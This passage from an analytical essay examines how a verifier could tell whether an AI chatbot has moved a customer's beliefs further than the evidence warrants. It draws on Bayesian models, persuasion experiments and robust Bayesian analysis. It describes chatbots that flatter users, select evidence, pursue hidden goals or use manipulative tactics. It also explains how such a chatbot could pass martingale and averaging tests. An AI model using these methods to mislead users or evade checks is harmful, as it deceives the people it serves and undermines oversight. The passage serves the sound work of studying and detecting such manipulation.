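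Aina also works out how far this can go. For each possible outcome, take the best fit of any story that produces the belief the persuader wants after that outcome. The persuader can produce all of these beliefs exactly when the fits add up to at least 1. With two possible quotes, the chatbot could take the customer to 60% after either one (0.5 + 0.5), or to 75% after one and 50% after the other (0.4 + 0.6). If she had started at 50%, there would be no limit, and the chatbot could make her certain of the claim whatever the installer charged.

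### Whether people choose stories this way

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with people playing investors and financial advisers. The investor saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company and estimated its current chance of success. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success had changed at the same time. The adviser sent the investor a story consisting of the year of the change and the chances of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate.

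Advisers moved investors in the direction they were paid to, even when both sides knew the adviser had no extra information. They also adjusted the rest of the story to support the estimate they wanted. For example, those who wanted a high estimate for the new chief executive gave the old one a lower chance of success, which made the story fit the record better.

In another version, investors chose between a human adviser's story and a computer's. Barron and Fries varied only the parts of the computer's story about the past, and left its claim about the present alone. When those parts fitted the record well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story. This is good evidence that fit persuades people, although the effect is much weaker than a rule under which the better-fitting story always wins. When the computer told the exact truth, investors still chose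 the human's story 49% of the time. (A third of the human advisers were paid for accuracy, so not all of these stories were attempts to mislead.)

Three attempts to protect investors failed on average. Telling them how their adviser was paid helped when the adviser was lying, but it may have hurt when the adviser was honest, and about 30% of the stories from advisers with an incentive to mislead were true. Hiding the company's record from the adviser didn't help either. The third, asking investors to work out their own explanation first, is the most relevant to a verifier. He could record the customer's original model by asking her before the chat how she reads the evidence, but this might not make her any harder to persuade.

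### Choosing what she sees

A chatbot can also leave the customer's reading of the evidence alone and select the evidence to suit her. The model in Batista and Griffiths has a consequence that matters for the tests a verifier might run. Suppose that 30% of customers, each of whom gives the battery a 30% chance, tell the chatbot it will pay for itself, and the rest say it won't. The chatbot then makes up the kind of calculation each customer would expect to see if she were right. It shows a favourable one to 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the overall share is

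0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%

The customers expected an honest chatbot to show a calculation exactly this often, 28% of the time. Their average belief afterwards is still 0.28 × 75% + 0.72 × 12.5% = 30%, even though the calculations were unrelated to any customer's battery.

This is an instance of Batista and Griffiths's result that the average belief doesn't move if users state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If the chats go on long enough, about 30% of the customers become certain that the battery will pay off and 70% become certain that it won't, whether or not it actually will. This chatbot would pass both the martingale test and the movement test, because its replies come exactly as often as the customers expect. To catch it, a verifier would have to find out which batteries paid off and notice that the customers' certainty had no connection with the results.

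Cruder flattery is easier to detect. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a fully sycophantic chatbot supports whatever opinion the user has just stated. A user who is 90% sure of something expects an impartial chatbot to support it 58% of the time. But she states that opinion 90% of the time, and the sycophantic chatbot supports it each time. Her belief rises by an average of 2.4 points in the next round, when the average change should be zero. Confident users therefore become more confident, and the regression that He and colleagues applied to language models' reasoning could detect this.

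In Batista and Griffiths's experiment with number triples, people started from 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. The full results show how much the AI's choice of further examples mattered:

| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
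| At random from triples that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As an unmodified GPT model | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Whether the AI was told to confirm or contradict a guess, it had to give examples that fitted the true rule, so it could mislead people without showing them a false example. The random condition lost more participants than the others (16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed), but this is unlikely to account for a gap of about 60 points. However, the task was abstract and the AI was the only source of new examples, whereas people thinking about a battery or an election have other sources.

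Requiring a chatbot to be truthful may therefore protect users less than one would hope. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, when users knew they might be flattered, a chatbot that could only select among true facts misled them more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selection is harder to detect statistically. These users were still misled less often than users who suspected nothing.

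### Flattery that still helps

Selective evidence doesn't always make people worse off. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make decisions in ten of thirty tasks, which included investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the AI than if they had not. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% predicted the opposite.

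This is probably because the AI also told people useful things they hadn't considered. It made them more accurate in tasks with a right answer. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it still didn't drive them further apart than having no AI at all.

This is a serious objection to treating one-sided advice as proof of harm. It doesn't contradict the simulations, which compare a flattering chatbot with an impartial one. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly compared a flattering chatbot with none, and studied single decisions, whereas the simulated users went through 100 rounds on one question. Their result means that a verifier can't work out from the number of arguments on each side whether a customer ended up believing too much.

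### What the true-model standard would need

A customer can pass the own-model standard at every step and still become certain of something false if she accepts the chatbot's story or assumes that it isn't selecting evidence to please her. One reply is that the true-model standard catches both errors. If the chatbot's calculation depends only on what she has just said, its true likelihood ratio is 1. She should have stayed at 30%, so her move to 75% fails by the full 1.95.

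The reply is correct, but it requires the verifier to know how the chatbot selects what it says. Suppose it flatters the customer half the time, always showing a calculation that agrees with her, and otherwise picks one honestly. The same favourable calculation then has a different weight depending on what she said beforehand:

| What she said | Probability of a favourable calculation if the battery pays off | If it doesn't | True ratio | Warranted belief |
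|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it will pay off" | 85% | 55% | 1.5 | 40% |
| "I doubt it will pay off" | 35% | 5% | 7 | 75% |

If a developer ran the chatbot on thousands of households but ignored what the customers had said, and half the customers were hopeful regardless of the truth about their batteries, the measured ratio would be 2. That ratio would be wrong for both the hopeful customers and the others. In a long chat, the selection might depend on everything the customer has written.

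The verifier also has to know which state is true for the households he uses to measure the likelihoods. For batteries, he can check records of old installations, but if the chatbot is discussing whether a new tax would help the economy, he may have no past cases where the answer is known.

When a chatbot persuades by interpreting evidence, the verifier also needs to know how strong that evidence is. A developer can rerun the chatbot to find out how often it shows a favourable calculation. But the chatbot didn't produce the neighbour's saving, so rerunning it won't show how strongly that saving suggests that a battery will pay off in the customer's house. That depends on the two houses, the weather and the price of electricity. Somebody would have to study these before the verifier could tell whether the chatbot's explanation had misled the customer or taught her something.

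## Can priors estimated from a population stand in for an individual's?

One customer's stated prior is too unreliable for the candidate guarantee, but random errors in such statements largely cancel out over many people. A verifier could therefore estimate a population prior, the distribution of priors across a group, and use it in place of the customer's own. He could estimate it from records of how often such claims turn out to be true, assuming that people have roughly learned those frequencies, or he could infer the priors that best explain people's answers.

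### Priors from real-world frequencies

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $10 million so far, or how long an 18-year-old man would live. They built a prior for most of the quantities from public records, including the earnings of 5,302 films, and applied Bayes' rule:

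p(T | t) ∝ p(t | T) × p(T)

Here T is the total, t is the amount so far and p(T) is the prior. They assumed that someone who comes across a film or a man is equally likely to do so at any point on the way to the total, so the likelihood p(t | T) is 1/T. Their prediction is the median of the posterior distribution of T.

The best way to predict depends on the prior. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts, so the best guess for a film's total is about 1.5 times its earnings so far. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess for a man's life span is about 75 whether he is 18 or 51. The students' median answers followed both patterns. For five of the eight quantities analysed, their answers were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions, although Griffiths and Tenenbaum had not fitted the model to those answers.

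People did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. The best guess of a reign's total length is the number of years so far plus a constant, which is about 6.5 years based on the historical record. The students' predictions were too high. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which is far too long. A prior based on that answer raises the constant to about 12.4 years and closely fits the first group's predictions. So people can know roughly what shape a distribution has and still get its scale wrong.

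Most customers' priors about home batteries are probably more like their priors about pharaohs than their priors about films. Suppose records show that 45% of batteries in houses like the customer's paid for themselves within ten years. If the verifier uses 45% as the customer's prior when the customer started at 30%, the customer's move to 75% implies a likelihood ratio of 3.7 instead of 7. That is close to the true ratio for the chatbot that picks among three calculations, so the verifier would pass the chatbot even though it had moved the customer too far.

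### Priors from people's answers

Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no agreed real-world distribution for time spent on hold to a telephone box office, so they inferred the prior that best explained people's answers. That prior was p(T) ∝ T^(−2.43), where T is the total wait. Under it, the best guess for the total wait is a third longer than the wait so far, so someone who has been on hold for three minutes should expect to wait four in total.

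This prior depends on the assumed likelihood. Suppose people think their chance of asking the question at a given moment is proportional to the time they have already waited. The likelihood is then 2t/T², and a prior of T^(−1.43) gives exactly the same predictions as the original prior. But if every wait lasts at least a minute, the original prior gives a 4% chance of waiting more than ten minutes, while the new one gives 37%. Collecting more predictions of this kind could not show which prior people hold.

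Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers (2017), in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, distinguish two uses of Bayesian models. One compares people with an ideal reasoner. The other estimates priors from people's answers to describe what they believe, without claiming that those beliefs are accurate or that people are rational. The second use suits a verifier better because he wants to know what customers believed, even if they were wrong.

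A hierarchical model estimates such priors for a whole group whose members differ. A simple version for battery customers has two equations:

aᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

bᵢ = aᵢ + λ + eᵢ, with eᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

In the first, customer i's prior log odds, aᵢ, are a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the second, her posterior log odds, bᵢ, equal aᵢ plus the log likelihood ratio of the message, λ, plus an error.

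If the verifier sees only posteriors, he can estimate their mean, μ + λ, and their variance, σ² + τ². With a million customers he could estimate these sums very precisely, but he still couldn't separate the terms. He could estimate μ by surveying a different group of customers before they chat, then subtract it to get λ. But that assumes customers follow Bayes' rule on average, because any average departure from the rule would be counted as part of λ. To test whether they follow it, he has to estimate λ another way, such as from repeated runs of the chatbot.

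The model also assumes that everyone reads the message the same way and that this customer is typical of the group. The verifier has to choose that group. Homeowners, people who visited the company's website and people who went on to chat may all have different average priors, and the customer belongs to all three groups.

Even a perfectly estimated population prior is weak evidence about one person's prior. If the population prior is centred on 30% with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 in log-odds, 95% of customers start between 6% and 75%. A verifier who knows only that a customer ended at 75% can't tell whether her belief rose sharply or didn't change.

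He can narrow this range by combining the population prior with her report. Suppose her report has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds. The formula used earlier for judging line lengths then gives the report a weight of 0.8 and the group's average a weight of 0.2, so the estimate for a customer who reports 10% is about 13%. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.45, more than twice the guarantee's tolerance of 0.2. This is only slightly less than the standard deviation of 0.5 he would have without the population prior.

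### A Bayesian crowd without Bayesian members

Each student in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study answered only one question about each quantity, so the study showed a close match with Bayes' rule only for the group's median answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) argued that the accuracy might come from combining many people's answers. In their alternative, each person remembers a few examples and names the smallest one that exceeds the figure in the question. Two examples per person were enough to explain the group's accuracy, and this account also fitted the variability of the answers better than assuming that everyone knew the full distribution.

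The same thing could happen with batteries. Suppose 30% of batteries pay for themselves, and each customer knows two randomly chosen owners and uses the share of them whose batteries paid off as her prior. Then 49% of customers start at 0%, 42% at 50% and 9% at 100%. Their average prior is exactly 30%, but no customer has that prior, and the 58% who start at 0% or 100% would not change their minds on any evidence.

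Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) replied with an experiment based on iterated learning, in which each answer generates the next question. The two theories predict very different results. Suppose someone remembers only two films, which earned $20 million and $60 million. If the experimenter tells her that a film has earned $30 million so far, she predicts $60 million. The experimenter then picks a new figure at random between zero and her prediction and asks again. Once a figure below $20 million comes up, she answers $20 million, and she keeps giving that answer because every later figure will be lower still than her answer. A Bayesian who draws her guesses from her posterior would go on giving varied answers.

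People's answers did not collapse the way the two-example theory predicts, and Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that individuals know a good deal about these distributions. The result is good evidence against that theory, but it doesn't show that every individual has the group's prior.

### Averages that look like underreaction

Using an average prior leads to errors even if every member of the group is a perfect Bayesian. Suppose half the customers start at 10% and the other half at 50%, and everyone receives a message with a likelihood ratio of 4. The first half move to 31% and the second half to 80%, so the average posterior is 55%. But a person who started at the average prior of 30% would move to 63%. A verifier who knows only the two averages would infer a likelihood ratio of 2.9, not 4, and conclude that the customers had underreacted.

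The error grows with the spread of the priors:

| Priors of the two halves | Average prior | Average posterior | Ratio the verifier infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 30% | 63% | 4.0 |
| 20% and 40% | 30% | 61% | 3.7 |
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 55% | 2.9 |
| 5% and 55% | 30% | 50% | 2.4 |

When people have different priors, their average posterior after favourable evidence is always lower than the posterior calculated from their average prior, because the curve of posterior against prior bends downward. After unfavourable evidence the curve bends upward, so the average posterior is higher than the one calculated from the average prior. Differences in people's priors therefore look like underreaction to both kinds of evidence.

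This error could lead to a false guarantee about influence. Suppose the message in the third row deserves a ratio of only 2.9, but the chatbot has persuaded everyone to treat it as 4. Each customer has overreacted by 0.32 in log odds, more than the tolerance, but the averages match a ratio of 2.9, so the verifier finds nothing wrong.

The verifier can avoid the error by converting each answer to log odds before averaging. In the example, average log odds rise from −1.10 to 0.29, a difference of 1.39, which is the logarithm of 4. He doesn't have to match each prior with its posterior, because the difference between the two averages doesn't depend on who gave which answer. However, answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, and people give such answers fairly often. He must replace them with other values, and the result may depend heavily on the values he chooses.

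### When the verifier can't see the evidence

So far the verifier has known that everybody received the same message. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* considers a harder case, in which he sees only the distribution of final beliefs and has limited knowledge of what evidence people received. Everyone starts from the same known prior. A number κ describes how people update:

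distribution of beliefs = (1 − κ) × Bayesian distribution + κ × everyone stays at the prior

κ is 0 for a Bayesian population, positive when beliefs stay at the prior too often (underreaction), and negative when they stay there too rarely.

Take any set of final beliefs, such as all those above 50%, and let m be the smallest share of customers who could end there if they were all Bayesian, given what the verifier knows about the evidence. A value of κ can explain the data only if, for every such set,

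observed share ≥ (1 − κ) × m, plus κ if the set includes the prior

Suppose every customer has a prior of 30%, and the verifier knows that at least 40% of them saw evidence strong enough to take a Bayesian above 50%. If only 28% end above 50%, the customers underreacted, whatever else they saw, because 0.28 ≥ (1 − κ) × 0.4 implies that κ is at least 0.3.

He can detect overreaction similarly. Suppose he knows instead that at least 20% of customers received no useful evidence, but only 10% are still at 30% afterwards. Then 0.10 ≥ (1 − κ) × 0.2 + κ, so κ is at most −0.125, and some people must have changed their minds without useful evidence. If both pairs of facts were true of the same customers, no value of κ would fit, and he would have to reject the model.

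This result is useful because he never has to find out which customer saw what. But he can learn only the average κ. A population in which 30% of people ignore all evidence and the rest are Bayesian produces the same data as one in which everybody has a κ of 0.3. And if he knows nothing about the evidence, m is zero for every set except the one containing all possible beliefs, so a population of perfect Bayesians always fits the data. A common prior is also a strong assumption for battery customers, whose priors might differ as widely as the hierarchical model above suggests.

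### Randomized comparisons

A randomized trial doesn't require knowing anyone's prior. The experimenter randomly assigns people to talk to the AI or do something else, so the two groups' average priors differ only by chance. If priors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and each group has 1,000 people, that difference will typically be about one point. A larger difference in average beliefs afterwards is therefore an effect of the AI. Randomization balances people's likelihoods, their trust in chatbots and anything else they bring to the conversation in the same way.

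*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds or chose between two health supplements. About a third then talked with a Gemini model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Another third talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

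The researchers counted a belief as flipped if a person began on one side of the midpoint and ended on the side that the AI or the cards were promoting. These are the shares of people who flipped, among those who started out on the opposite side:

| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

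In finance, the odds of a flip were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards. In health, the AI with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. It was also less likely than the cards to strengthen the preferences of people who already leaned toward what it was promoting. The health cards were focus-group reviews, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest people may have found more convincing than the cards on other topics.

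Such a trial measures influence only relative to its baseline. A result of "no effect" here means that the AI moved people about as much as one-sided cards did, and the cards moved many people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) instead used a conversation with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic as the baseline, which comes closer to measuring the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. The same chatbot could show little effect when compared with the cards and a large effect when compared with the neutral conversation.

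The definition of a flip also loses a lot of information. A change from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a change from 5 to 49 does not, though if the ratings were probabilities, the first would take a likelihood ratio of 1.08 and the second a ratio of 18.

Results from one population may not carry over to another. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a verifier who tested a chatbot in one country would have little basis for certifying it in another.

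### A persuader people didn't ask for

How people come to talk to the AI also matters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

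Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

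This is strong evidence about the average user of a general-purpose chatbot, and it is reassuring about elections. But the average combines how often the subject came up with how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If only a tenth of users raised the policy, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on each of them would produce the same average as a tenth of that effect on everyone. The result is less reassuring about sales, because a customer who opens a chat about home batteries has raised the subject herself, so her situation is probably closer to the open conversation.

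### Whether the shift was warranted

None of these effects shows that people ended up believing too much. The 21-point shift might have come from good arguments that people hadn't heard. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI may have done well in finance partly because conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details, something a good adviser would also help them do.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Instructing it to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. Two trials could therefore report the same average shift even if one chatbot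 had corrected people and the other had deceived them. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they already know which claims are true, and even then they don't know how far people should have moved in the right direction.

Looking for manipulative tactics doesn't settle the question either. In conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found such tactics in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a hidden goal, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs. This is only a correlation, and the AI might resort to such appeals when someone is already resisting.

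A trial can test an average version of the candidate guarantee if the verifier has measured the AI's true likelihood ratio separately. He compares people who saw the AI's message with people who had a neutral chat that left their beliefs alone:

average log odds after the message − average log odds after the neutral chat = average log likelihood ratio + average departure

The neutral group provides the average prior, so he doesn't need to ask people for their beliefs beforehand. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, he could estimate the left side to within about 0.09, well inside the tolerance of 0.2. Subtracting the measured log likelihood ratio from that estimate gives the average departure from the true-model standard.

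This is probably the most practical use of group data for a guarantee, but departures in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a message with a true likelihood ratio of 7 reaches customers who all start at 30% and should move to 75%. If half of them overreact and end at 89%, while the other half underreact and end at 52%, the average departure in log-odds is zero. The chatbot passes even though every customer is off by five times the tolerance.

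### Who was affected

A trial also can't identify the people whose minds the AI changed, because nobody experiences both treatments. In the finance experiment, 35% of people flipped after reading the cards and 65% after talking to the manipulative AI. The share of people who would flip after talking to the AI but not after reading the cards could be anywhere from 30% to almost 65%. At the low end, everyone else would respond the same way to either treatment. At the high end, nearly 35% of people would flip after reading the cards but not after talking to the AI.

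If a particular investor flipped after talking to the AI, the chance that she would not have flipped after reading the cards could be anywhere from 46% to nearly 100%. More participants would make the two percentages more precise but would barely narrow this range. Knowing more about each person could narrow it, for example if the AI had a large effect on beginners and none on experienced investors. Even then, the verifier would learn only how often the AI made a difference among people like her. He would also need to know whether flipping was in her interest before he could say that the AI had harmed her.

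## Do bounds over many possible priors and likelihoods give a usable guarantee?

A verifier who can't determine a customer's prior or likelihoods could work with a range for each. This approach is called robust Bayesian analysis. James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, including the likelihoods. The verifier chooses a prior set, which contains the priors he considers possible, and a similar set of likelihoods. He then works out every posterior they could produce.

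### Intervals

For a yes-or-no claim, this takes two multiplications:

lowest posterior odds = lowest prior odds × lowest likelihood ratio

highest posterior odds = highest prior odds × highest likelihood ratio

Suppose the customer's stated prior of 30% could be wrong by ten points either way, so she started between 20% and 40%. The verifier also judges that the chatbot's payback calculation has a likelihood ratio between 2 and 5. Her posterior odds can then range from 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to 0.667 × 5 = 3.33, a posterior between 33% and 77%. She ended at 75%, which is within that range, so she passes. If the verifier caps the ratio at 4 instead of 5, the highest posterior falls to 73% and she fails.

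The customer, the chatbot and the message are the same in both cases. Only the verifier's opinion about the likelihoods has changed:

| Highest likelihood ratio allowed | Highest posterior from a prior of 20% to 40% | Does 75% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | No |
| 4 | 73% | No |
| 5 | 77% | Yes |
| 20 | 93% | Yes |
| No limit | 100% | Yes |

A tolerance of 0.2 in log odds would move the cutoff from 4.5 to about 3.7, but he would still have to choose a cutoff. Measuring her prior better doesn't remove the problem either. If he knew she had started at exactly 30%, the cutoff would be 7, but without a limit on the ratio she could end at any probability and still pass.

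This test is also lenient, because she passes if any combination of prior and likelihoods in the sets explains her final belief. The guaranteed safe AI scheme instead requires the verifier to check the specification for every member of the set. Across the combinations here, her departure from Bayes' rule could be anything from −0.11 to 1.79 in log odds. She may have followed the rule almost exactly, or the chatbot may have moved her nine times as far as the tolerance allows.

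No final belief could pass the strict test in this example, because the highest and lowest posteriors are 1.9 apart in log odds and a tolerance of 0.2 on each side covers only 0.4. To certify anyone, the verifier would need bounds on the product of that person's prior odds and likelihood ratio, with the upper bound at most about 1.5 times the lower. With wider bounds, he can catch gross violations but cannot certify that there was no violation.

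### Doubt about the elicited prior

It is arbitrary to treat a prior of 40% as possible and one of 41% as impossible. A common alternative is the contamination class, which mixes the elicited prior with an unknown one:

prior = (1 − η) × elicited prior + η × any other distribution

Here η (which statisticians usually write as ε) is how much the verifier doubts the elicited prior. Berger and Berliner (1986) studied the range of posterior probabilities over this class in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*.

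If the customer reports 30% and η is 10%, her prior is at least 0.9 × 30% = 27% and at most 27% + 10% = 37%. A message with a likelihood ratio of 7 then raises her belief to between 72% and 80%. But if someone reports 1%, with the same η, their prior could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, and the same message could raise their belief to anywhere between 6% and 46%.

"Any other distribution" is very permissive. For the number of years the battery will take to pay for itself, the unknown part could put half its weight on two years and half on fifty. In 1989, Sivaganesan and Berger narrowed the class by requiring the unknown part to have a single peak, and they calculated the resulting ranges for the posterior mean, variance and probabilities.

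The verifier can treat likelihoods in the same way. In the model of distrust from *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the customer gives the announced process a probability of 80% and some alternative process 20%. If the verifier has no idea what alternative she has in mind, he gets these ranges for someone who starts at 30%:

| Announced likelihoods | Possible likelihood ratios | Possible posteriors |
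|---|---|---|
| 70% and 10% | 2 to 9.5 | 46% to 80% |
| 7% and 1% | 0.27 to 32 | 10% to 93% |

The announced ratio is 7 in both rows, but the range is much wider for the rarer message. For the exact wording of a chatbot's reply, which is rarer still, this method excludes almost nothing.

### Reporting a ratio instead of a verdict

The verifier can avoid choosing a cap by reporting the smallest likelihood ratio that would excuse the change of belief:

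smallest excusing ratio = lowest possible posterior odds / highest possible prior odds

For the customer who moved from 30% to 75%, it is 7 if both reports are exact. It drops to 4.5 if her prior may have been 40%, and to 3.5 if her posterior may also have been only 70%.

Readers of the report can then judge whether the message could reasonably be that much more probable when a battery pays off than when it doesn't. A ratio of 4.5 seems reasonable for a calculation based on her own electricity bills and absurd for a compliment on her kitchen. Readers still have to judge likelihoods, but they can see exactly what they are judging, and people who disagree about the likelihoods can use the same report.

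Under the true-model standard, the verifier can also compare the number with the chatbot's measured ratio. The chatbot that picks the best of three calculations has a true ratio of about 3.6. If the customer's posterior was exactly 75%, even a prior of 40% requires a ratio of 4.5, which exceeds the true ratio by 0.23 in log odds, slightly more than the tolerance. But if her posterior may have been 70%, the verifier can't rule out that her change was warranted.

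A long conversation makes large changes easier to excuse. A total ratio of 4.5 spread evenly over ten messages needs a ratio of only 1.16 from each, and few people would dispute that a single sales message carries that much information. The verifier would need to judge the conversation as a whole, including how much the messages repeat one another.

### When evidence widens the interval

Evidence can widen the range of possible beliefs instead of narrowing it, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) review cases of this effect, called dilation, in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. In a paper the year before, they had worked out which sets of probabilities are prone to it.

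Suppose the verifier knows that the customer's prior that the battery will pay off is exactly 30%. The chatbot ends its message with either a green or a blue icon, and the verifier doesn't know what she thinks the colours mean. She might give green a probability of 75% if the battery pays off and 25% if it doesn't, or the other way round, or anything in between. The likelihood ratio of green is then between 1/3 and 3, so after she sees it her probability could be anywhere from 12.5% to 56%. The same is true of blue, so whichever icon appears, the verifier goes from knowing her exact probability to knowing only a wide interval.

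The martingale property still holds under any one reading of the colours. But the reading that gives her the highest posterior after green also gives her the lowest after blue, and the interval for each colour includes the extremes of both readings.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. If the customer would buy a battery at any probability above 25%, she would buy with a prior of 30%. But if she herself were unsure what the icons meant, she would have no clear answer about whether to buy after seeing either one, and might prefer not to look.

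Dilation is a problem for a guarantee because a chatbot can pass the lenient test more easily by being obscure. A message that could mean almost anything produces a wide interval, so nearly any belief passes. If the chatbot states its evidence clearly, the interval is narrower and fewer beliefs pass.

The interval widens only because the set allows a connection between the icon and the battery. If the verifier knew that the customer considered the two unrelated, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and her probability would stay at 30%. This resolves the paradox when the evidence is plainly irrelevant, but not when the verifier doesn't know how the customer reads a message.

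Another option is to replace Bayes' rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) proves that if there are finitely many possible messages and Bayes' rule is applied to each member of the set, at least one message will fail to narrow the interval. It also explores other updating rules that can narrow the interval whichever message arrives. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) warns that such narrowing seems to produce knowledge "out of thin air", and argues that choosing an updating rule amounts to choosing an assumption about how the information came to be missing. In the battery example, a rule that gave a narrow answer would contain a hidden assumption about what the icons mean to the customer, which the verifier doesn't know.

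### Small differences, opposite conclusions

The verifier's model of the customer can be nearly correct and still give completely wrong posteriors. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that two people whose models are as close as you like can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions, and that a slight change to a prior and model can produce any posterior.

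Suppose the chatbot states payback times to the nearest day, so any particular figure is improbable. The customer thinks the figure she saw has a probability of 0.1% if the battery pays off and about 0.014% if it doesn't, which gives a ratio of 7. Now change her model by moving less than 0.1% of probability from this figure to others:

| Change to her model | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from 30% |
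|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 75% |
| Figure has probability 0.0001% if the battery pays off | 0.007 | 0.3% |
| Figure has probability 0.0001% if it does not | 1,000 | 99.8% |

In each state, the probabilities that the three models give any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so no survey of her expectations could tell the models apart. Owhadi and colleagues use the same mechanism in an example where a model with a tiny gap around the observed data point moves an estimate from about a half to nearly 1.

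Sorting the messages into kinds removes the problem in this example. If the customer gives favourable calculations a probability of 70% under one hypothesis and 10% under the other, and each figure is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, her posterior stays between 74.8% and 75.2%. Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Brittleness appears when the outcomes are continuous, or close enough to continuous, and the analyst knows only finitely many facts about the distribution that produced them.

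Critics object that the damaging models are absurd because they are tailored to the exact data observed and make that data almost impossible in most states. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole approach. They also say that the bad models are not isolated, since more data creates more ways for a model to go wrong.

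They then test the obvious remedy, which is to limit how improbable the data can be. In the example, an analyst wants to know how much of an unknown distribution lies above a threshold, and the highest estimate before the data is 0.5. Every distribution in the set must give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. The highest possible estimate afterwards is

1 / (1 + 1/α²)

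If α is 1, this is still 0.5, so the method is perfectly robust but nobody can learn anything from it. It rises to 0.8 if α is 2 and to 0.99 if α is 10. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

The formula is the same as the interval rule. When α is 2, the data can be at most four times as probable under one distribution as under another, and a ratio of 4 raises a belief from 50% to 80%. If the limit applies to each data point separately, the range of possible estimates widens quickly. When α is 1.1 per point, the highest estimate from the same 50% start is 87% after ten points and nearly 100% after fifty.

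In a follow-up post, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) discussed a related fragility in where beliefs end up after a great deal of data. The statistician Christian Hennig asked in the comments why anyone should worry about it, since Bayesians can avoid priors that rule out the truth. Owhadi and Scovel agreed for models that include the process that produced the data, as long as the possibilities are bounded. But they replied that if the model leaves out that process, even a smooth and reasonable prior may not be robust. Customers' models of chatbots surely leave out the real process, although a single sales chat contains far less data than this result assumes.

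The main lesson for a verifier is how to build the sets. A set of all models close to what the person told us may allow any posterior, even though it seems cautious. Directly limiting the likelihood ratio of each kind of message prevents this.

### A limit that holds for every prior

If the verifier limits the likelihood ratio tightly enough, he doesn't need to know the prior. Suppose that no message from the chatbot is more than four times as likely in one state of the world as in another. A Bayesian who knows this can multiply or divide her odds by at most 4:

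| Prior | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior |
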